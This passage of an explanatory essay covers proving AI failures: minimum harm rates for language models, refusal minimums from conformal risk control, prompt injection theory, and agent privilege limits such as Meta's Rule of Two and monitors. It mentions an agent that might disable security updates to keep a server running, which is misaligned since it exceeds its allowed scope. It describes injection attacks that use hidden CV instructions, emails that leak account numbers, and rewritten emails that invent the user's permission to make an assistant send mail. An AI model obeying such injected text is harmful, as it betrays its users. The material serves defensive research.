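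The NSA's advice alone would not persuade many cryptographers, because the agency's job also includes intercepting communications. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency once put a secret weakness in a standard random number generator. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the new advice because the replacement algorithms are relatively new.

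A hybrid connection addresses much of this worry by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker must break both. Valsorda reports that the NSA, which previously opposed hybrids, now allows them. An operator who distrusts the agency can therefore follow this part of its advice without giving up the old algorithm's protection.

According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST has the clearest authority over civilian standards but had issued only one statement by 4 December, which named no algorithms. NIST can hardly deprecate an algorithm without identifying it, so it cannot yet apply the graded system it used for SHA-1. Soghoian also understands that the outsiders who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Allowing a few independent cryptographers to state what they had checked and how practical the attack was would give the public much better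 evidence without revealing the method.

### Disclosing in stages

Withholding a method gives defenders time, and Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The SHA-1 researchers also withheld their method, but they named the function, published the proof and set a date for releasing the code. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first and then supported a public warning, but their statement gives no date for naming the algorithms. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time. The companies observe that American laboratories are not the only ones, and an attacker who finds the same weakness gains the most while users don't know which algorithm to abandon.

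The companies could publish a hash of their technical reports now, which would let them prove later that they had written the reports by December 2026, though not that the reports are correct. They could also demonstrate the attack now if it is practical to run. An outside cryptographer would generate a new key pair and destroy the private key, and the companies would then produce a valid signature under the public key. This would show that they can forge signatures and reveal which algorithm is broken, but not the method.

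### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that someone holds evidence that passes a stated check, without showing them the evidence. The classic version starts by translating the check, such as "these two files differ and have the same hash", into a network of points joined by lines. A person who knows two such files can colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The proof then runs as follows:

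1. The prover swaps the three colours at random and covers every point.
2. The verifier picks one line, and the prover uncovers the points at its two ends.
3. If the colours match, the prover has failed. If they differ, the prover covers everything, swaps the colours again and repeats.

The verifier sees only two different colours each time, which reveals nothing about the files. A prover without a valid colouring must have at least one bad line. In a network of 1,000 lines, the chance that such a prover goes undetected for 10,000 rounds is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Practical systems use more efficient mathematics and produce a proof that anyone can check later. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar et al., 2023) produced such proofs for known software flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug that leaked private data from web servers.

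A proof like this normally reveals which algorithm has failed, because the verifier has to know what is being checked. The prover can hide the algorithm too by proving a broader claim, such as having forged a signature under at least one of ten algorithms. That would show the warning was real, but operators would not know which of the ten to stop using.

An attack that requires too much computation to run poses a harder problem, because the companies have no forged signature to use in a proof. They would have to prove a theorem about how many steps the attack needs. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the argument, but cryptographers would still need to read the theorem to judge whether it describes a real threat.

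## Language models: proven minimum rates of harm and error

One harmful answer from a language model does not show how often the model would give another, whereas one forged signature is enough to prove that a cryptographic algorithm is broken. A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a question a thousand times and answer it dangerously on the next try. Researchers have therefore begun to prove minimum violation rates for language models. Once a company sets a limit on errors, a minimum error rate also determines how many questions the model must refuse.

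### More answers than anyone can check

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, a question has about 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers.

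Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lumos* that the methods for proving properties of small networks do not scale to language models, lose too much precision and need access to parameters that companies keep private. They also consider some failures inevitable because there are so many possible inputs, and other researchers reach the same conclusion from how all language models are designed. If so, establishing how often a model fails is more useful than trying to prove that it never does. The violation rate for a single question is the probability that the model's answer breaks the specification.

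### What a thousand samples prove

The simplest approach is to ask the question many times and count the harmful answers. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn such a count into limits on the true rate. If x of n independent answers are harmful, their 95% interval runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit U:

- L is the rate at which x or more harmful answers would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. It solves Σ C(n,k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = x to n. If x is 0, L is 0.
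- U is the rate at which x or fewer harmful answers would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. It solves the same equation summed from k = 0 to x.

Suppose a study finds 4 harmful answers in 1,000. The chance of finding four or more would be 2.5% if the true rate were 0.109%, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 1.02%. These two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval. The lower end can serve as a failure certificate, because at most 2.5% of studies done this way would report a lower end above the true rate.

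If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the upper limit U satisfies (1 − U)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives U = 0.37%. The lower limit is zero, so the sample doesn't prove that the model ever gives a harmful answer. It is also weak evidence of safety, because at a rate of 0.37%, someone who asked the question another 1,000 times would have a 97.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A test in which an AI agent never succeeds supports an even weaker safety guarantee if the agent can keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing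 the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, the same guarantee holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

### Adding up the harmful branches

Sampling is an expensive way to prove that a rare harm exists. If one answer in ten million is harmful, a researcher needs about ten million samples to expect to see one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid this by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. They treat the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token, and search it as follows:

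1. Run the model on an unfinished answer to get the probabilities of the next token, and extend the answer with each of the 10 or 20 most likely ones.
2. Pass each extended answer to a judge, which is a program or person that labels text harmful or harmless.
3. If the judge labels an answer harmful, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, add the product to a running total and stop exploring that branch.
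4. Otherwise keep the branch, and continue with whichever unfinished answer looks most likely to turn harmful.

For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After B, the next token is C with probability 0.2, and the judge labels "B C" harmful. This branch adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the total. The search then finds a harmful answer beginning with A, with probability 0.003, which brings the total to 0.023. The model therefore answers harmfully at least 2.3% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because branches the search has not reached may also contain harmful answers.

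The total is an under-approximation, as a proof of failure requires. Unlike a statistical limit, it cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample. It does assume that once an answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows.

Nazeri and colleagues guide the search by comparing the network's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The search favours probable branches whose activity resembles the harmful examples. If this guidance is poor, the search finds less, but the minimum is still valid because the total includes only answers the judge has labelled harmful.

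They tested seven combinations of a model and a request for hazardous information. The models were Microsoft's Phi-4 and two small Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Tree search and ordinary sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. These are the results at temperature 1.0, with a choice of 20 tokens at each step:

| Test | Model | Harmful rate from sampling (95% interval) | Minimum rate from tree search | Minimum expected harmful answers in a billion requests (tree search) |
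|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-4 | 0 to 28.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00003 |
| 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 408 |
| 3 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 9.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 43 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 11.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 18 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 6.8% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 224 |
| 6 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 to 13.1% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 to 23.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0000006 |

In the first five tests, sampling found no harmful answers, while tree search proved that the model would sometimes give one. But the width of the intervals implies that 1,000 tokens produced only 11 to 69 complete answers, so a larger sample might have found harm in some of these tests too. Still, sampling could hardly have established a rate as low as 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one harmful answer in 2.5 million.

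In the last two tests, sampling did much better than tree search. In test 7, it put the rate at 2.7% or more, nearly 50 trillion times the minimum that tree search had proved. The search had evidently missed almost all the harmful branches, so a tiny proven minimum is not evidence that harm is rare.

### A billion requests

Multiplying a minimum rate by the number of requests gives the minimum expected number of harmful answers. In test 2, a billion requests would produce at least 408 on average, and someone who kept asking would have an even chance of getting a harmful answer within about 1.7 million tries. In test 1, a billion requests might well produce none. The proof that Phi-4 can fail is just as rigorous, but on its own it gives an operator little reason to restrict deployment.

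The billion requests must all be repetitions of the same request to the same model at the same settings. If only one request in ten million is the one from test 2, a billion requests include it about 100 times, and the proven minimum is then an expected 0.00004 harmful answers. A service with many users would need bounds for many different requests to estimate its total number of harmful answers.

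The settings matter because temperature changes every probability in the tree. In test 2, the proven minimum falls from 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0 to 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2. A company that hosts the model could reasonably try capping the temperature, but the lower minimum does not prove that a cap works, because the search may have found less of the harm that remains. Sampling at temperature 0.2 showed only that the rate was below 3.8%.

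The search can also reveal where a failure begins. Nazeri and colleagues found an odd token that was improbable but regularly ranked among the model's ten most likely choices. Whenever it appeared, it led to harmful answers. A developer could block that token or retrain the model on the harmful answers. Retraining changes the probabilities, so the old minimum would no longer apply and the developer would have to repeat the search.

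Most of the judges in these tests were short lists of words. A list makes the calculation reproducible, but it counts an answer as harmful even if a listed word appears in a warning, and it misses dangerous answers that use other words. The 408 answers counted as harmful each contain a listed word, but someone still has to check how many would help a person do harm.

The method also requires the model's token probabilities and internal activity. An outside researcher can get these for an open model, but only the developer of a closed model can run the search or let someone else run it. Nazeri and colleagues tested only fairly small open models and expect that larger ones may be harder to search efficiently.

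### Bounds from both sides

A minimum rate of harm can prove a model unsafe, but proving it safe requires a maximum. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) also calculate a maximum, by subtracting the total probability of the answers that the judge has found harmless from 100%. If harmful answers account for 12% of the probability so far and harmless ones for 60%, the true rate lies between 12% and 40%. Their program always continues with the most probable unfinished answer. They prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

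Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if more than 10% of the model's answers to it would break the specification. They tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on toxic language, insecure code and leaked email addresses. Each test used 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. For toxic language, with a trained classifier as the judge, the results were:

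| Model | Proved risky | Proved not risky | Undecided | Minimum average rate of toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 60.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 76.3% |

These minimum rates are high enough to matter in practice, at least for people who try to provoke the model. Whether they matter also depends much less on the number of requests than it does for Nazeri and colleagues' minimums, because anyone who tries a few such prompts on the three worst models will probably get a toxic answer.

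The same paper compares its method with a reimplementation of the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues, using 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. The paper's method proved more prompts risky for every task and model, for example 47 against 20 for Gemma on toxic language. Favouring probable answers seems to work better than favouring suspicious ones when the aim is to show that harm is common. The comparison did not test which method is better at finding very rare harm.

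More computation can settle undecided prompts. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, following branches down to a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99, but took 28 times as many runs of the model. Most of the newly settled prompts were not risky, so an operator who had blocked all the undecided prompts as a precaution could then have reopened 69 of them.

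Exact bounds require short answers. Wadhwa and colleagues limited them to 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence, because the number of branches grows quickly with length. The method cannot yet handle harmful instructions that run to several paragraphs. The bounds also apply only to the model's raw probabilities at temperature 1.0.

A restriction that relies on reading the reasoning some models write before answering can let insecure code through. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases from two reasoning models in which the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

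Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone can remove an external filter from a model whose parameters are public. A rule that blocks certain prompts is useful for a hosted service, but the developer of an open model has to act on a proven failure rate before release.

### Many prompts and whole conversations

Researchers extend such results beyond the prompts tested by drawing prompts at random from a large, defined set and applying the Clopper-Pearson interval to the results. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 toxic-language prompts from 5,000 combinations. Gemma was risky on 281 of the 300, so with 95% confidence it is risky on at least 90% of the 5,000. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the 90% figure remains a valid minimum.

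Chaudhary and colleagues developed Lumos, a programming language for describing such sets. The user draws a graph whose points are the parts of a situation, such as a car, a barrier and rain, and the program assembles random prompts from it. Their main example tests models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator. With 200 images for each condition, the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers included these:

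| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78 to 88% | 3 to 10% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89 to 96% | 50 to 62% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49 to 61% | 79 to 90% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19 to 30% | 58 to 71% |

In the rain, Qwen2-VL's answer is wrong at least 90% of the time. The turn was always possible in this test, so the wrong answer was to advise against it, and in the example from Chaudhary and colleagues the reason given is poor visibility. They call the result a critical safety failure, but a car that followed this advice would get stuck more often than it crashed. Llava's mistakes about stopping are more worrying, because one of its answers described the road as clear when a barrier stood directly ahead.

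Both failures depend on the weather, which a car can detect, so an operator could write a rule to avoid them. But the rule would have to differ by task, because forbidding Llava in the rain would prevent its use when it is better at judging whether to stop.

Lumos can also use BEAVER on each prompt it draws. With prompts designed to extract private email addresses, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing one, averaged over ten sets of prompts. But when Chaudhary and colleagues took one ordinary answer per prompt at the model's default settings, between 1% and 6% of answers revealed an address, a difference they attribute to the settings. A developer should therefore measure the rate at the settings users will have, and a rule based on the lower rate has to prevent users from changing those settings.

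Harm can also build up over several messages. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) arranges harmful questions in a graph and connects those with similar meanings. A random path through the graph gives a conversation that moves between related questions. In the most advanced version, described in an article of the same title, the path adapts to earlier steps, as a determined attacker would. A second language model judges whether the replies are catastrophic, and the Clopper-Pearson interval gives limits on the rate of catastrophic conversations. For the worst model, the proven minimum was as high as 70%.

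This figure is strong evidence against relying on the model's own refusals when a user is trying to get around them, provided the judging model labels replies correctly. Like any violation rate, the figure depends on the inputs chosen, so it does not mean that 70% of ordinary conversations end in catastrophe.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum probability that a model stays safe over several turns. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, ten turns are safe with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and twenty with at least 36%. Unlike Wang and colleagues' minimum, which is evidence of actual failures, this one does not prove that 40% of ten-turn conversations go wrong, because the true probability of safety may be far higher. The guarantee also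 covers only small edits to a message's text, such as a few changed characters, and not an attacker who rephrases the request.

### How many questions a model must refuse

Some companies let a model answer only when it seems reliable enough. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for answering so that the error rate stays below a target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a version that starts with questions whose correct answers are known. The method gives each of the model's answers a confidence score, for example by checking how often repeated attempts agree, then starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it adds a statistical margin to the error rate among the answers above the threshold, and it stops when the sum exceeds the target. With 500 answers above the threshold and 90% confidence, the simplest margin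 is √(ln 20/1000), or 5.5 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 14% would meet a 20% target but 15% would not.

Kotte proves that if the model makes too many errors overall, no such method can meet the target without refusing a minimum share of questions. The proof uses four quantities:

- μ is the model's average loss if it answers everything. The loss on a question runs from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a completely wrong one.
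- α is the target, the highest average loss permitted on the questions that the model answers.
- M is the largest loss that can occur on a question.
- p is the share of questions that the model answers.

If the model meets the target, the questions it answers contribute at most αp to the overall average. The questions it refuses would have contributed at most M each, or M(1 − p) in total. Therefore

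μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and rearranging this gives the minimum share of refusals:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

If a model gets 80% of questions completely wrong and the target is at most 20% errors among delivered answers, the company must withhold at least (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%, of the answers. Out of 100 answers, it can deliver all 20 right ones and 5 wrong ones, which is exactly 20% errors. One more wrong answer would raise the rate to 6 in 26, or 23%.

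That calculation assumes the company can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a real system has to refuse more. If the confidence score carries no information, 80% of the answers above any threshold are still wrong, and the company has to refuse everything. Kotte tested six open models on NQ Open, a benchmark of factual questions, and they were wrong about 80% of the time on average. No combination of model, score and statistical margin could guarantee an error rate of 20% or less at any threshold, although the best score distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

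M matters when no answer is completely wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.4, the target is 0.2, and no single answer loses more than 0.5 (M = 0.5). The minimum refusal rate is 0.2/0.3, or 67%, compared with 25% if an answer could lose 1. With the lower M, the losses are spread more evenly across answers, so each refusal removes less of the total.

Because of this minimum, a company whose model has an 80% error rate and whose target is 20% must send at least three-quarters of the questions to a person or another system, use a better model, or accept a higher target. Changing the confidence score or the statistical method cannot lower this minimum, just as no controller could stop the car within 50 m. The minimum can be lower for a better model. On a test of picking out names in text, with a 10% target, the minimum refusal rate was 35.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 15.6% for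 one with 72 billion.

The company has to estimate the error rate from a sample, so a careful rule would use the lower confidence limit of that estimate. If 800 of 1,000 test answers are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 77.4%, and using it reduces the minimum refusal rate from 75% to about 72%.

The same formula converts a proven minimum rate of harm into a minimum share of answers to withhold. On average, at least 76.3% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to Wadhwa and colleagues' 300 toxic-language prompts were toxic. A company that allowed at most 1% of delivered answers to be toxic would have to withhold at least (0.763 − 0.01)/0.99, or 76%, of the answers to those prompts. It would probably do better to block prompts of that kind, since identifying the few acceptable answers would take a very accurate filter.

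A refusal rule also needs checking after deployment, because the questions may change. When Kotte set thresholds on one collection of questions and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not reduce the number of trials that exceeded the target. A monitor that also learned whether the refused answers would have been correct stayed within the target in all 16 trials, by refusing whenever it lacked enough evidence. Kotte proves that a system that learns only from the answers it delivers cannot guarantee the target if the questions may change in any way. To guarantee it, the company therefore has to keep checking whether the refused answers would have been correct.

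## Prompt injection and impossibility theorems: restrictions argued from the design of language models

A minimum rate of harm proved for one language model applies only to that model. Some restrictions are based instead on how all current language models work, so they also cover models that nobody has tested. The best-known ones address prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

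Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. The recruiter's program gives the model a single text, called the prompt, containing the recruiter's instructions followed by an applicant's CV. If the applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the applicant for interview, the model may follow that instruction. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's computer. The danger is greater when the model is part of an agent, a system that can also use tools such as email or a web browser, because a hidden instruction may make the agent send private files to a stranger.

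### Why the weakness may be permanent

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that developers may never completely eliminate prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, compared it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands, because it receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

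Developers can mark untrusted passages, scan them for attacks, or train a model to prioritize the developers' own instructions. In David C's view, these methods reduce the risk, but they only impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He concludes that developers should limit how likely an attack is and how much damage it can do. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

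This argument is based on the models' architecture and supported by repeated failures. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists attacks that revealed the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing and stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites a study in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past twelve recent ones. Each successful attack proves that the attacked system can fail. Together, the attacks are good evidence, but not proof, that the next defence of the same kind will fail too. The lack of a built-in boundary makes failure possible, but a model might still learn to respect the boundary every time. David C allows for this by writing only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem.

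Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Their specification is that a model's decisions about refusing requests and using tools depend only on what untrusted text means, and not on how the attacker words or encodes it. The proof has three steps:

1. The model cannot always tell where a piece of text came from. If its internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, even the best possible test for telling them apart errs at a rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the two differ on a scale from 0 to 1. At a TV of 0.9, the test is wrong 5% of the time.
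2. The untrusted text enters the same calculation that decides whether to use a tool.
3. The same request can take infinitely many forms, and training covers only finitely many, so correct behaviour in training guarantees nothing about the rest.

These steps support the claim that training alone cannot guarantee that a model meets the specification. But the proof concludes that the model breaks the specification on some untested wording. This does not follow, because the model may handle that wording correctly even though its training did not guarantee it. Researchers also trained the collision avoidance networks on finitely many examples, and verification tools later proved some of their properties for infinitely many inputs. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a particular model meets the specification, just as a failed search for a barrier certificate does not settle whether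 a system is safe.

Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The wording of the replies changed, but they acknowledge that this does not break the specification. Other researchers had already provided better evidence by finding strings of meaningless text that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Those strings are counterexamples for the models that complied.

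### Limits on what an agent may do

If an attacker might take control of a model, a cautious designer can limit what the model is able to do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. If the prompt contains text from several people, the model gets only the privileges of the least trusted person.

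The rule treats every reading of untrusted text as a successful attack, so it requires no estimate of how often attacks succeed. The worst outcome is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the remaining tools. This over-approximates the failure region, since most emails from strangers contain no attack. According to The Record, the rule's proposer acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

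A less severe rule comes from Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three powers: reading untrustworthy text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent may have at most two of them in one session. An attacker who wants to steal a user's email needs all three, because the agent must read the hidden instruction, open the inbox and send out what it finds. Meta gives an example of withholding each power:

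| Agent | Power withheld | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent inside a company | Reading untrustworthy text | The agent reads only material from approved authors |
| Web research assistant | Reaching private data | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Travel assistant | Acting freely | The user confirms every booking and payment, and the agent opens only links supplied by trusted sources |

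An agent that needs all three powers must work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions. It can also change powers during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

An agent with only two of the powers can still do some harm. The travel assistant cannot pay anyone without approval, but a hidden instruction could make it recommend a fraudulent hotel, and the user might approve the booking without looking closely. Meta acknowledges both kinds of problem and presents the rule as temporary, until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

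Government advice goes further. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Prompt injection is only one of their reasons. Even with no attacker involved, an agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. A developer who solved prompt injection would therefore have answered only part of the case for these limits.

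### What separation can guarantee

The main reply to the NCSC's argument is that a developer can put the boundary outside the model. Dongol describes two such designs. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. FIDES labels each piece of text by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before every tool call. Pant and colleagues exclude systems like these from their theorem because an external program makes the decisions about tools.

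In November 2026 Dongol published computer-checked proofs of what some of these designs guarantee. They cover agents that fix a plan from the user's request before reading anything untrusted. A separate program, the monitor, allows or denies each use of a tool. One example works as follows:

1. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary.
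2. The email comes from an attacker and tells the model to open a web address that contains the account number.
3. If the model obeys and the monitor allows it, the attacker's website receives the number.
4. If the monitor withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the model can still try to open the address, but the monitor denies the request.

Dongol proves that this kind of agent leaks nothing extra if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem holds however gullible the model is, provided that each hidden instruction triggers a single use of a tool and that the model does not use the secret to decide when to obey. The NCSC's privilege rule rests on much the same idea, and the theorem provides a safety guarantee for one version of it.

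The monitor has to withdraw the tools by the time the agent reads the email. If it withdraws them one step later, the model can follow instructions in the email before the tools are gone. Waiting until the agent is about to look up the account number is also too late, because the agent's memory may already hold other private data.

The protection from human approval also depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves one use of her email tool for a reply, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data instead. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact text, the monitor allows only a message with that text. This difference matters for Meta's rule, which relies on approval whenever an agent has all three powers.

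"Nothing extra" means nothing beyond what the attacker could have learned from an agent that runs the same plan and never obeys hidden instructions. Under this definition, an assistant can send Alice's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, since that is its job. But the definition can be too weak. Suppose an agent's job is to tell callers whether a four-digit code they guess is correct, and an injection makes it send the code itself. The definition still counts the agent as secure, because an attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, even though one message now reveals what might have taken thousands of guesses.

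The guarantee covers leaks but not other damage, such as files deleted on an injected instruction. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. The developer must make sure every use of a tool passes through the monitor and that the attacker cannot see which requests the monitor refuses. If Alice wants a reply sent after the agent has read the email, an agent that has lost its email tool cannot send it. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every request would pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

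*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, gave discouraging results for two defences that control an agent's privileges from outside the model. Progent lowered the agents' usefulness score by 64 to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. A simplified version of CaMeL lowered the score less. Neither defence reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. The researchers had adapted both defences to agents that type commands into a computer, and they warn that the results do not extend to every version. The results do not contradict Dongol's proof, which applies only to systems that meet all its assumptions.

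Official advice in 2026 still treated prompt injection as an open problem. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). In August, the NCSC urged organisations to isolate their agents, oversee them and control their access tightly, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

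### Claims that an agent cannot check

Separating instructions from data does not help when the attack is a false statement. Someone might email an employee's agent to request a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the right response depends on whether the statement is true. A design that stops the agent from acting on anything in an email would also make it ignore genuine approvals.

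Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a limit for cases where the agent sees exactly the same information whether the approval is genuine or forged. The agent must then pay with the same probability, q, in both cases. It pays the forger with probability q and refuses the genuine claimant with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates add up to 100%. An agent that pays 10% of the time pays 10% of forged claims and refuses 90% of genuine ones. The limit applies to any model, however capable, and to a human clerk with the same information.

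The theorem does not show that such indistinguishable cases exist in every system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up approvals in the company's own records, the two cases no longer look the same.

This condition makes the theorem more useful for judging a product than Pant and colleagues' result. An engineer can list the claims an agent acts on and identify any it cannot check. If there is one, the agent cannot both pay every genuine claim and refuse every forged one, whichever model the developer installs. Similarly, no controller can help the car that is less than 56.25 m from its obstacle. The remedy is to give the agent a way to check the claim or to take the decision away from it.

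Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also attacked an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. In each of 150 test scenarios, the user asked only for a summary, and the attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email. The unrefined attack emails worked less than 1% of the time. A second model then repeatedly rewrote each email in response to the assistant's behaviour and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. A developer who tested only the unrefined emails would have thought the assistant nearly safe, as happened with the random simulations of the collision avoidance networks.

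Training a model to resist injected commands may not help against false claims, and may even make them more effective. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a Llama model that wrongly sent an email in 54.0% of cases where the message claimed an authority that the user had not given. A version trained to resist prompt injection did so in 88.2%. Yet in *INFUSE*, the same kind of training was the only added defence that measurably reduced successful attacks. The most likely explanation is that the training targets text that looks like a command, and false claims of permission don't look like commands.

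### Some model fails, but perhaps not this one

Researchers have also studied whether a filter outside the model could catch dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no outside filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

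The theorem establishes only that there are models for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem does not show that filtering fails for any model on sale. Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem about checking neural network controllers has the same limit.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that first look artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft that exploited a seemingly contrived flaw to take more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason to look for the weakness in real products, but it does not show that they have it. Ball and colleagues also conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their proof supports this if it means that no such filter is guaranteed to work for every model, but it does not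 show that a particular filter will fail in a particular product.

However, one exception is enough to refute a universal claim. The theorem therefore disproves any vendor's promise that its fast filter will protect any language model without access to the model's internals. A buyer should ask how the filter performs with the model it will protect.

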